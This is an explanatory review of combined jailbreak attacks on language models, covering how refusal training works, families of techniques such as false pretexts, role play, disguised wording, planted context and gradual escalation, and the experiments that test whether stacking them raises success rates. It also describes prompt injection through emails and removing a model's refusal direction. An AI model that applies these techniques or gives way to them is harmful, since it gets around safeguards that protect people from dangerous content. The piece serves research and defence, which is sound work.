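# Combined jailbreak attacks on language models: how they work, how well they succeed and how well defences hold

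## Refusal training, jailbreaks and what counts as a combined attack

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to decline some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or breaking into someone's computer. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model answer such a request anyway. People have traded jailbreaks online since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the many known techniques include giving a false reason for asking, setting the request in fiction and disguising its wording. A combined attack is a jailbreak that uses two or more techniques together. Some papers call it a composite, a compound or a chain, and call the techniques primitives or mutators. A jailbreak that uses persuasion or a false pretext, as a con artist would, is a social-engineering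 prompt.

It is hard to show that combining two jailbreak techniques works better than using one, because the answer depends on how researchers count techniques and what they compare the combination with.

### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first pretrain a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written for governments, they show it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text, but it does not consistently answer questions or decline them. Developers instil these behaviours in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (often called instruction tuning when the aim is a helpful assistant), the model learns to imitate good replies to instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback,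 people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly.

Refusal training uses the same tools. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, sets out the simplest version: mix some harmful prompts, each paired with a polite refusal, into the ordinary examples. For a prompt x and a target reply made of the pieces y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the quantity

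−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each piece of the reply, given everything before it. The formula is identical for a cake recipe and for a refusal. Nothing in it defines harm, so whatever the model learns about harm it has to infer from the examples. Surprisingly few are needed. The same paper cites 2023 work in which a refusal share of about 5% was often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts, though that is a figure for ordinary toxic prompts and not for ones that somebody has reworked to get past the training.

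*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares plain imitation with two more elaborate training methods. One is imitation of replies that include written reasoning before the decision, and the other is preference optimisation, in which the model sees a chosen and a rejected reply to the same prompt. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they write their own attacks and train the model to refuse those too (described by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*), but new attacks keep appearing.

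Classic refusal training is part of the problem. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), describes it as teaching models to make a yes-or-no decision based on the user's apparent intent. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that sought the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the focus of safety training from the request to the reply. Each reply to a safety-related prompt earns a reward of h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both scored from 0 to 1, so a serious violation earns nothing however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, this made replies safer on dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and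 harmful uses) and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones. A model trained this way may give a general, harmless reply to a dangerous question, so a tester who counts every reply other than a flat refusal as a jailbreak will count too many.

### What surrounds the model

Most people use language models as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A company can also add classifiers, which are separate models that screen for harmful content. An input classifier checks the request, an output classifier checks the reply, and other monitors track the model's internal activity or its written reasoning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's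 strategy, adds manual audits and access rules. For example, a company can reserve a dangerous capability for vetted users or restrict an account that often triggers the monitors.

Developers call this layering defence in depth. Each layer has weaknesses, and even classifiers can fail against attacks designed to beat them, but an attack on the full product has to get through all the layers at once. A success rate therefore applies only to the set-up tested. A jailbreak that defeats refusal training in a laboratory test may still fail in the product because an output classifier blocks the answer. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the external layers. They can also remove its refusal training by training it further, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary.

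### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defined jailbreak attacks in a way that much later work follows. The attacker is a user who wants an on-topic response to a prompt P, which asks for something the model was trained to avoid. The user submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get that response.

Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, although people often use the same name for both. The attacker is typically a third party. For example, a stranger sends an email containing instructions, and an assistant that reads the user's email carries them out with the user's account. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) traces the term to 2022 and to an analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. By March 2024, Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised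 the term, was complaining that people used it to mean jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), Damianakis and Psounis (2026) define a jailbreak by its goal, getting content that safety training forbids, and an injection by its method, overriding instructions that the model should trust. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because the content isn't forbidden. If someone wraps a forbidden request in a sentimental story and sends it to a model that has no other instructions, that is only a jailbreak. Some attacks are both. McHugh adds that many injections simply steer an agent into using permissions it already has, so there is no refusal to defeat. Research on injection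 still shows how attackers build their texts, but its success rates don't apply to jailbreaks.

### The families of technique

Persuasion and false pretext give the model a reason to comply. The user claims a profession, cites an authority, pleads urgency or argues that the request is harmless. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) attributes the effect to training data, because a model that learns from vast amounts of human conversation also learns how people respond to pressure and appeals. These techniques depend on the model considering the reasons people give, as a good assistant does.

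Role play and fiction attacks ask the model to speak as a character, or to write a story in which the forbidden material belongs to the plot. They rely on the model's skill at staying in character. These techniques are close to persuasion, and Damianakis and Psounis distinguish the two by who takes the role. They count a user's claim to be a doctor as persuasion, and an instruction for the model to act as a doctor as role play.

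Disguise changes a request's form but keeps its meaning, by rewording, translating, encoding or splitting it. It works only if the model can recover the meaning and its refusal training does not cover that form. A more capable model can therefore be more vulnerable. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 could follow some disguised inputs that the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand.

Planted context gives the model false evidence of earlier compliance, such as invented exchanges in which an assistant has already answered similar requests. *JailBound* (2026) classes this as an abuse of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples and continue it.

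Gradual escalation starts with innocent questions and moves towards the forbidden one over several turns. It works only if the model treats each message as a reasonable next step from the last and does not reassess where the conversation is heading. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, has 5,796 entries for gradual escalation, the most of any family with a reported count, compared with 3,707 for role and scene and 34 for obfuscation. Because researchers built the benchmark around conversations, these counts do not show what attackers do in general.

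Other lists group the techniques differently. Giarrusso and colleagues have seven families. Damianakis and Psounis have six classes containing 34 techniques, and they put gradual escalation under persuasion, treating it as a series of small commitments spread over several turns. The research organisation FAR.AI uses a list of 67 techniques. Whether an attack counts as a combination depends on the list. If a user claims to be a lecturer and says that the answer is for a class, that is one technique (persuasion) on a coarse list, but a combination of two on a finer one, a claim of authority and an educational pretext. A supposedly single technique can also turn out to be a combination. Wei and colleagues tested several popular prompts from a public sharing site as attacks in their own right, and noted that the most successful one combined techniques.

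Attacks that use a single technique may be unusual. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen public benchmarks and found that the median template used three techniques from two classes. Only 38.3% stayed within one class. Most of the templates were for injection attacks, so the exact figures may not hold for jailbreaks.

### Three ways of combining

The simplest combined attack puts several techniques into one message. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's report on tests of commercial models, sorts these techniques by function. Some carry the harmful request and could be used alone as an attack. Others only support the request, as a persona or an appeal to false authority does, and others transform its wording. The report also distinguishes a composite, which is a choice and arrangement of techniques, from a variant, which is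 one fully written-out version of a composite. Testers can only run variants, and if one fails, another variant of the same composite may still work. A paper that tested a single wording of each combination therefore provides less evidence about the combination than its results table suggests.

An attacker can also spread techniques over a conversation, with a pretext in one turn, a story in another and the real request near the end. Giarrusso and colleagues collected attacks of this sort from 48 master's students, who each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model. The 1,364 conversations contain an average of 2.95 adversarial prompts each. The attacker can choose each new technique to suit the model's last reply. Each message may look harmless when read alone, which makes defence difficult. Planted context can also resemble a conversation, but the whole fake exchange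 arrives at once, so the model has no chance to refuse at an earlier turn.

In an automated search, a program chooses which techniques to combine. This is useful because twenty techniques make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, before any choice of order or wording. A random search draws combinations from the list and tests them. An adaptive search, which Timm and colleagues call dynamic and left out of their tests, uses the target's responses to decide what to try next. Either kind may produce a single message or a whole conversation, so search is a way of finding attacks rather than a third form of attack. The best of a thousand candidates will look more effective than it is, because it was selected partly by luck, unless the researchers test it again on requests that weren't used in the search.

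### Success rates and baselines

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a real answer, as judged by a person or another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals reached rather than attacks that worked. If an attacker makes fifty attempts at one request and only the last succeeds, many papers record one success out of one.

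The number of attempts can outweigh every other factor in a jailbreak's measured success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues analysed a comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 replies per request to choose from and the second had one. They also sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, fifty times each at a setting that makes replies more random, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the success credited to clever methods in this literature may come from repeated attempts.

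A claim that combining helps therefore needs a comparison. The usual one is the best-single baseline, the success rate of the strongest ingredient used alone. A stricter one is the tried-in-turn baseline, the share of requests answered when the attacker tries the ingredients separately, one after another. For two techniques that succeed independently of each other, with rates p₁ and p₂, the tried-in-turn rate is

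1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose one technique works on 20% of requests and another works on 30%, independently of the first. Both fail on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of requests, so at least one works on the other 44%. If the combination works on 40%, most papers would report a gain because it beats the better technique by ten points, even though an attacker who used the two techniques separately would have got more answers.

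The formula assumes that the two techniques succeed independently, which is often a poor assumption. If the stronger technique succeeds on every request that the weaker one does, trying both gets 30%, and the combination at 40% is a true improvement. If the two succeed on entirely different requests, trying both gets 50%. Since some requests are easier than others for any technique, the real figure will often fall below the formula's. It is better to count the requests on which at least one technique succeeds. Wei and colleagues did this with what they called an adaptive attack, which counts as successful on a request if any of 28 attacks succeeds. Any study that keeps results for each request can do the same for the techniques it combines.

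The tried-in-turn baseline also allows two attempts, while the combination gets one. With a second, independent attempt, the combination's success rate would rise from 40% to 1 − 0.6² = 64%, but it would stay at 40% if the combination always fails on the same requests. Which comparison is fair depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone running a downloaded model can retry freely, so a combination is of little use to them if it succeeds less often than its component attacks tried in turn. An attacker whose account will be suspended after a few flagged messages has reason to prefer whatever is most likely to work the first time, so the best-single baseline is the relevant comparison.

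## Explanations of why combining techniques might work

If a combined attack does no better than its strongest technique, that technique alone can explain the result. If it does better, the techniques may strengthen each other, and researchers have proposed several ways this could happen. Much of this work builds on Wei and colleagues, who traced jailbreaks to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, two weaknesses in safety training.

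### Competing objectives

A chat model goes through several kinds of training, which don't always favour the same reply. Pretraining favours likely continuations of a text, instruction tuning favours doing what the user asks, and safety training favours refusing some of those requests. An attacker can exploit this conflict by writing a prompt for which a refusal would be an unlikely continuation and would also fail to follow the user's instructions.

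Wei and colleagues added harmless-looking instructions about the style of the reply to harmful requests. They suggest that GPT-4 followed these instructions because developers penalise models for refusing harmless ones, and that pretraining then made the model likely to continue, because ordinary text that begins cooperatively rarely turns into a refusal. One such attack worked on seven of 32 requests, but on only two when the researchers replaced its instruction with a neutral one. Another worked on eight, but on none when they reversed its instructions. The attacks therefore depended on what the instructions said, not just on the presence of extra text.

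Pretexts can work in a similar way. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) classifies claims of an educational or research purpose as attacks that exploit competing objectives, because such claims appeal to the model's training to be helpful.

The conflict is visible in the training formula. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose methods GPT-4 inherited. Its reinforcement learning maximises, roughly,

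r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · L,

where r is a score for reply y to prompt x, learned from human ratings. KL measures how far the model π has moved from an earlier version π₀, and L measures how well it still predicts ordinary pretraining text. The weights β and γ are fixed in advance. Only the first term directly rewards safe behaviour, while the other two hold the model close to what it was before. A larger model trained on the same formula would have the same conflict. Wei and colleagues suggest that a full solution may require developers to build in human values from pretraining onwards.

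### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a rare language or a text encoding without having seen examples of refusals in it. The model can still apply its abilities to such input, but it may not refuse harmful requests. Disguised requests are the clearest example, but Wei and colleagues also list unusual output formats and long runs of unrelated requests.

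They call for safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter built on a weaker model cannot flag a request it cannot decode. As models gain abilities, developers have more to cover, so the gap between capabilities and safety mechanisms can widen with scale. But parity addresses only one of the two weaknesses. A model could recognise every harmful request and still answer some because its training to be helpful outweighed its safety training.

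Developers have since closed much of the gap for disguises they know about. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), testers made roughly 50,000 attempts on each model with fixed disguises and obtained 80 harmful replies from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5. Single-message persuasion also rarely worked, but its success rates, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5, were at least ten times higher. This difference fits the idea that developers can train models on ever more disguises but cannot remove the conflict between helpfulness and safety. The figures can't show how either model would respond to an untried disguise.

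### Using both weaknesses at once

A simplified example shows why attacking both weaknesses at once might succeed when attacking either alone fails. Suppose a model refuses whenever its internal signal that a request is harmful, s, is stronger than its tendency to answer, h. For a plain request, let s be 10 and h be 4. A disguise alone lowers s to 6, and a pretext alone raises h to 8, but the model refuses in both cases because s is still larger than h. With both, s is 6 and h is 8, so the model answers. Trying the two techniques in turn would have failed on this request, so the combination beats even the stricter of the two baselines.

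Two techniques that exploit the same weakness could also combine to make a model comply, but this is less likely because the second may have little left to change. If one disguise has already taken the request outside what the safety training covers, another may not reduce the chance of refusal much further.

Nobody has measured s and h in this form. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they say they confirmed their hypotheses only indirectly. Their strongest attacks were combinations, but all three combinations that they built themselves exploited both weaknesses. They did not compare these with combinations that exploited only one, so their results cannot show whether exploiting both matters or whether any extra technique would have helped as much.

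### The counting argument

Wei and colleagues also suggest that combinations may be the hardest attacks to defend against because there are so many. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 12 techniques in *Compositional Jailbreaking*. Order matters because each technique rewrites the previous one's output, so the 12 techniques make 132 ordered pairs and 1,320 ordered triples. Choosing k different techniques from n gives n!/(n − k)! ordered combinations.

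Timm and colleagues point out that techniques also have their own settings. With five settings for each technique, the 132 pairs become 3,300 variants and the 1,320 triples become 165,000. Bugnot and colleagues ran every pair, with one setting per technique, on 520 harmful requests and three models, which produced 205,920 replies. They stopped at pairs because of the cost, as triples would have required ten times as many replies.

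Shida and colleagues conclude that developers cannot realistically cover every combination in training. In a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack they tried, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play, but other techniques still worked on it.

However, a large number of attacks calls for a large number of defences only if a defence has to recognise each input separately. Refusal training doesn't have to work that way. If a model learns to find the request inside whatever surrounds it, that skill applies to thousands of combinations. A check on the answer can ignore the input, because if 1,320 triples all seek the same forbidden instructions, a successful answer to any of them will contain much the same material. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) separates safeguards that act on the input from those that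 act on the output for testing purposes. An output check still has to be able to read the answer, so the case for safety-capability parity applies to it too.

The count also includes combinations that don't work. On any one model, only 5–14% of the 132 pairs that Bugnot and colleagues tested (about seven to eighteen pairs) kept both techniques intact and worked better than either one alone.

### Overload

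Shida and colleagues attribute their results to overload. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose training includes deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about whether a request is safe before it answers. Their attack combined false pretexts with an extra task for the model to perform alongside its answer. In their account, the model has limited resources for reasoning, and every added task leaves less for judging safety. The model has also been trained to choose which of two conflicting instructions to obey, but this doesn't help because nothing in the attack contradicts the developer's instructions.

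The researchers inferred overload from the success rate without measuring the safety reasoning itself, and other explanations fit that rate equally well. A pretext gives the model a reason to help, and an odd mixture of tasks may fall outside its safety training. Shida and colleagues cite the same result as evidence of mismatched generalisation. If overload were the cause, a heavier load should also produce more jailbreaks, but all three ingredients together succeeded in five of seven categories of harm, the same number as the best pair, though seven categories are too few to reveal a small difference.

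A better test would vary the difficulty of the extra task while keeping its length, format and familiarity constant, and would give the model no new reason to comply. It would also measure the safety judgement directly. gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning, so researchers could count how often that reasoning addresses whether a request is harmful, and record what it concludes. If overload is the cause, harder tasks should make these safety checks rarer or more careless, and refusals should fall as a result. If the reasoning still identifies the harm but the model answers anyway, competing objectives would be the better explanation.

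Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a measurement in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, a study of models that reason at length before answering. In a pilot test on 100 harmful requests, the model s1-32B complied with 27% when the researchers cut its reasoning short, 51% when they let it reason as usual and 80% when the prompt encouraged extra reasoning.

They then looked inside another model, Qwen3-14B. By comparing its average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, they found a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity that goes with refusing. Removing this pattern raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it to harmless requests cut compliance from 94% to 1%. The pattern therefore has a large influence on whether the model refuses, and its strength can serve as a measure of the safety judgement:

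R = ⟨h, v⟩,

where h is the model's activity at the last piece of the input and v is the refusal direction. As the amount of unrelated reasoning grew, R fell for harmful requests and changed little for harmless ones. The model also paid less attention to the harmful words. When the researchers disabled the components involved in this shift, refusal behaviour changed, which suggests that the shift is part of the cause.

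Zhao and colleagues call the effect refusal dilution. It resembles overload, but they varied the length of the reasoning, not its difficulty. A model that spread its attention evenly would give 50 harmful words 5% of its attention in a text of 1,000 words and 0.5% in a text of 10,000, however easy the rest was. More reasoning doesn't always weaken refusal. On GPT-5-mini, their attack worked on 36 of 50 requests at the minimal reasoning setting, 38 at low and 34 at high, with no clear trend.

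Research on models that read images has produced similar hypotheses. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) found that blurring or distorting an image of a harmful request made jailbreaks more likely. It suggests that the effort of reading suppresses the safety judgement, and it reports that refusals returned when the model transcribed the text and judged it in separate steps. This fits the overload explanation, but transcription also turns an unfamiliar image into plain text, which safety training covers well, so mismatched generalisation predicts the same improvement.

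*The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) examines puzzles that require a model to reason across several images. It measures load by attention entropy, −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, where aᵢ is the share of attention on part i of the input. A low value means the model is concentrating on a few parts. The researchers found correlations between this measure and unsafe replies, and suggest that models near the limit of their ability concentrate on the puzzle and neglect safety. They did not test whether changing the entropy changes refusals, so the cause remains uncertain.

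### Do different techniques work in the same way inside the model?

If every jailbreak changed the same thing inside a model, combining techniques would only strengthen that one change. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for such a common mechanism. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on five open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families, with three to eight billion parameters each. They recorded each model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything, and trained probes (small classifiers) to predict from this activity whether the jailbreak would succeed. Half of the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

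When the training data included every attack method, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% of the time on the other two. The researchers then tested probes on a method left out of their training data, repeating this for each of the ten most successful methods. Average accuracy usually fell below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Ministral was an exception, with probes transferring better between attacks. The paper describes the model as lacking explicit safety training.

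The best type of probe had found a pattern that affects the models' behaviour. When the researchers altered the models' activity in the direction this probe associated with jailbreak success, average compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41%. Altering it in the opposite direction cut compliance to about 5%.

These results make it plausible that a combination can exploit several weaknesses at once. They also imply that a safeguard trained to spot one technique may miss another. But the effects of separate mechanisms don't necessarily add up, since one technique could undo the internal change that another produces. Kirch and colleagues did not compare combinations with the individual techniques in them, and some of their 35 methods were already combinations. The one that worked best on Ministral was the popular prompt that Wei and colleagues had identified as a combination.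 Kirch and colleagues also accept that their probes may have missed a shared feature.

Techniques might start from different features of the prompt but weaken the same refusal signal, possibly the one along the refusal direction that Zhao and colleagues measured. In that case, a second technique would help only until the signal became too weak to produce a refusal, and a third might add nothing. Researchers could check this by measuring the signal under each technique alone and then under the combination.

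### Why combining can fail

A successful jailbreak requires the model to understand the request, agree to answer it and give an answer that meets the attacker's goal. If u, c and q are the probabilities of these steps, each given the ones before it, the success rate is

u × c × q.

A second technique can raise c, the share of understood requests that the model agrees to answer, and still lower the overall success rate. Suppose a pretext alone succeeds 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time. Adding a disguise raises c from 0.5 to 0.8, but the model now understands only 70% of the requests and only 75% of its answers are useful, so the success rate falls to 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42%.

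These explanations apply only if both techniques survive in the final prompt, and one may erase the other. Bugnot and colleagues had a language model apply each technique in turn, then used classifiers to check whether both were still present. For DeepSeek's chat model, the median pair kept both techniques in 134 of 520 prompts, about a quarter. Techniques that changed individual characters often destroyed the effect of their partner, while those that changed the argument usually survived together. Bugnot and colleagues report that roughly half of all pairs failed to preserve both techniques, but they had set the pass mark at the median, so about half would fail whatever the data. Their procedure also made no repairs between steps, so an attacker who edited the prompt by hand could avoid some of these failures.

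Even if both techniques remain intact when combined, the model may not understand the resulting prompt. When Wei and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 Turbo requests in one standard encoding, 91% of the outcomes were neither a refusal nor an on-topic answer, and their complex combinations did not work on that model at all. More capable models such as GPT-4 have less of this protection.

An extra technique is also of little use once another has overcome the refusal, and it may spoil the answer. Bugnot and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if it was unsafe and did what the request asked, so a garbled answer counted as a failure. Their strongest technique generally did worse in combination than alone. *Poisoned Skills* (2026) tested jailbreaks hidden in instruction files for AI agents. An attack that already combined two techniques succeeded 44.8% of the time on average. Adding one disguise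 left the rate almost unchanged at 43.4%, and adding another cut it to 30.1%. Neither disguise improved the average, even though more than half of the original attempts had failed. The averages don't show whether the second disguise led to more refusals, more misunderstandings or worse answers.

Adding a technique to a working jailbreak may reduce the quality of the answer less in the most capable models than results from older models suggest. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, some of which combined several techniques and 19 of which used ciphers to disguise the request and the reply. As the title indicates, the models kept their capabilities.

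## Experiments that test techniques alone and together

Researchers can tell whether two jailbreak techniques strengthen each other only if they test them separately and together, on the same requests and model. Few have done so, and their results conflict. A 2023 experiment found large gains from combining techniques. A 2026 experiment tested every pair of twelve techniques and found gains in only a small minority of pairs, and another found that adding a second technique to a strong attack usually made it less successful.

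### Combinations that researchers chose

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 in April and May 2023. They took 16 of their 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and adapted the other 16 from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset. Developers had used similar examples to guide safety training, so these requests were hard to get answered. Each model gave one reply to each combination of attack and request, at a setting that makes it pick the most likely text instead of sampling at random. The researchers labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, a harmful on-topic answer or an unclear outcome. They did not grade the answers for accuracy, so a jailbreak that produced a poor answer still counted as a success.

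Their smallest combination joined a text encoding with two kinds of instruction about how to write the reply. The table compares it with the same three techniques used separately. The first tried-in-turn column assumes that the techniques succeed independently, and the second gives the lowest and highest values possible given each technique's separate success rate.

| Model | Each technique alone | Tried in turn, if independent | Tried in turn, possible range | All three together |
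|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22%, 25%, 34% | 61% | 34–81% | 56% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0%, 16%, 38% | 48% | 38–53% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28%, 28%, 3% | 50% | 28–59% | 0% |

On GPT-4, the combination got answers to 56% of requests, 22 percentage points more than the best single technique. If the techniques fail independently, all three fail on 0.78 × 0.75 × 0.66 = 39% of requests, so an attacker who tried them one after another would get answers to the other 61%. The difference between 61% and 56% is about two requests out of 32. The 95% confidence interval for the combination's 18 successes in 32 requests is roughly 39% to 72%, so the data can't settle which approach was better.

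Claude's result is clearer. Used alone, the three techniques succeeded on 0, 5 and 12 requests, so at least one of them worked on at most 17. The combination worked on 21, including at least four requests on which every technique had failed alone. This conclusion doesn't assume that the techniques succeed independently of one another.

At the opposite extreme, the combination worked on none of the requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, although two of the techniques worked on more than a quarter of them when used alone. Wei and colleagues labelled all 32 outcomes of the combination unclear. The model also failed a harmless general-knowledge question presented in the same way. It could not read the encoding, which prevented the other two techniques from working.

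Wei and colleagues also tested larger combinations. Adding a fourth technique raised the success rate from 56% to 69% on GPT-4 and from 66% to 84% on Claude. Adding a fifth, along with some formatting constraints, raised the rate to 94% on GPT-4 but lowered it to 81% on Claude, a difference of one request. Used separately on Claude, the four techniques in the 84% combination could have succeeded on at most 25 requests between them, while the combination succeeded on 27. On GPT-4, the independence formula gives an estimate of 81% to 84% for the five techniques, depending on which of two similar versions of one technique is included. The combination's 94% is higher, but the estimate relies on the assumption that the techniques succeed independently.

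Adding a fifth technique seems unlikely to make the attack on Claude more successful. With all four in place, the model refused none of the 32 requests, and the five remaining failures were all unclear outcomes. Another technique could not reduce refusals further, but it could make the prompt harder to follow.

The first test used only 32 requests, and the researchers knew them while designing the attacks. They therefore repeated the test on 317 new requests, which they did not look at until they had collected the data. GPT-4 wrote these requests, and the researchers kept only those that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. The two largest combinations worked on 93% and 86% of the new requests on GPT-4, and on 87% and 89% on Claude. The high rates in the first test were therefore not due to luck or to fitting the attacks to its requests. Because of the cost, the researchers ran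 only their three best attacks on the new requests. All three were combinations, so the larger test does not measure how much combining techniques added.

It does offer a check on the independence assumption. Only two of the three attacks worked on Claude. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on 0.13 × 0.11 = 1.4% of requests, and at least one would succeed on 98.6%. The observed figure was 99%. For the three attacks on GPT-4, the same calculation gives 99.9%, but the observed figure was 96%. All three failed on about 13 requests, when fewer than one would be expected if their failures were independent. Some requests were evidently harder than others for any attack on GPT-4. If that was also true for the three simple techniques, then 61% is too high an estimate of what they would achieve in turn, and the combination may have done as well or better. Wei and colleagues had the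 labels needed to count how many of the original 32 requests at least one of the three techniques succeeded on. They published that count only for all 28 attacks together, and at least one of those succeeded on every request on all three models.

In April 2026, Shida and colleagues reported a larger increase. Their attack on gpt-oss-20b combined an educational pretext, an expert persona and an additional task. The headline attack success rate rose from 14.3% to 71.4%.

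Those percentages are one-seventh and five-sevenths. The researchers wrote ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm, 70 in all, but their results table counts successful categories, and they do not explain how they decided from ten results whether a category was a success. If one harmful reply in ten was enough, a technique that worked on 1.5% of prompts would be expected to succeed in about one category of seven, and one that worked on 12% in about five. The reported 71.4% would then be about six times the success rate per prompt. If most of the ten prompts had to succeed, the figure would be much closer to that rate.

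With only seven categories, a rise from one successful category to five could also be due to chance. Suppose the full combination succeeded in the same category as the single ingredient and in four more. If the two attacks were equally good, all four differences would favour the same attack with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. If the combination instead failed in the category where the single ingredient succeeded, the evidence would be weaker. The rise is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even though it is large as a percentage.

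The more serious gap is that Shida and colleagues tested only one of the three ingredients alone, so their 14.3% baseline can't be taken as the success rate of the best single ingredient. The three pairs succeeded in two, three and five categories, and the two stronger pairs shared an ingredient that was never tested alone. That ingredient might have succeeded in five categories by itself. If so, combining would have added nothing, and the reported gain would come from comparing a strong technique with a weak one. The paper also plots success as rising with the number of ingredients, but some of that rise comes from averaging the best pair, which matched the full combination, with two weaker pairs.

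### Testing every combination

In May 2026, Bugnot and colleagues tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 techniques on 520 harmful requests. Testing every pair shows how often combining techniques helps, which a researcher who tests only promising combinations can't find out. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model. The researchers deliberately chose models that refused plain harmful requests but had weaker protections than the newest systems, because weak techniques would nearly all score zero on a very resistant model, leaving no differences to compare.

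Most of the techniques rarely worked alone. The average success rate was 11.9% on DeepSeek's model, 14.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. Much of that came from one technique, a fictional setting, which succeeded on 63.1%, 69.9% and 46.6% of requests respectively. The other eleven averaged about 7%, 10% and 3%.

A pair had to pass two tests to count as a successful combination. The first was persistence, which required the classifiers to find both techniques in the final prompt at least as often as they did for the median pair. On 266 prompts that the researchers had labelled by hand, the classifiers were right 91.67% of the time on average. If the errors of a pair's two classifiers were unrelated, at least one of them would be wrong on about 16% of prompts.

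The second was a best-single test. For techniques a and b, with attack success rate S, the pair passed if

S(a then b) > max(S(a), S(b)).

Only 5–14% of the pairs passed both tests on any one model, and no pair passed on all three. Pairs that passed the first test often failed the second. When the researchers paired one instruction-override technique with four others, both techniques remained in an average of 338 of the 520 prompts, but the attacks succeeded only 0.76% of the time.

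A combination must be compared with the better of its techniques, as the results for fictional settings show. Several weak techniques did much better once the researchers added fiction, but the pairs consistently did worse than fiction alone. Comparing the pairs only with the weak techniques would have made it look as if combining techniques caused an effect that fiction produced on its own.

Bugnot and colleagues report no significance tests or confidence intervals, and a pair passed if its measured rate was higher by any margin. For example, a technique might work on 15% of requests when tested on all 520, while a pair is tested on 134 prompts, the median number for DeepSeek's model. If the two are treated as separate samples, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to seven percentage points in either direction. Combining techniques may therefore have had no benefit in some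 of the pairs that passed and a small benefit in some that failed.

The low pass rate implies that the typical pair was worse than the better of its two techniques, whether or not the few pairs that passed were really better. If every pair had been exactly as good as its better technique, random variation would have let a little under half of them pass the second test. About 66 pairs per model passed the first test, so roughly 30 should have passed the second by chance, but only about seven to 18 did.

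Bugnot and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer between models to differences in how developers trained them. Chance could also explain it, because a pair that passed by luck on one model would not be especially likely to pass on another. They do, however, name three pairs that passed on both DeepSeek's model and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Running the successful pairs again on new requests would show which gains were not due to chance.

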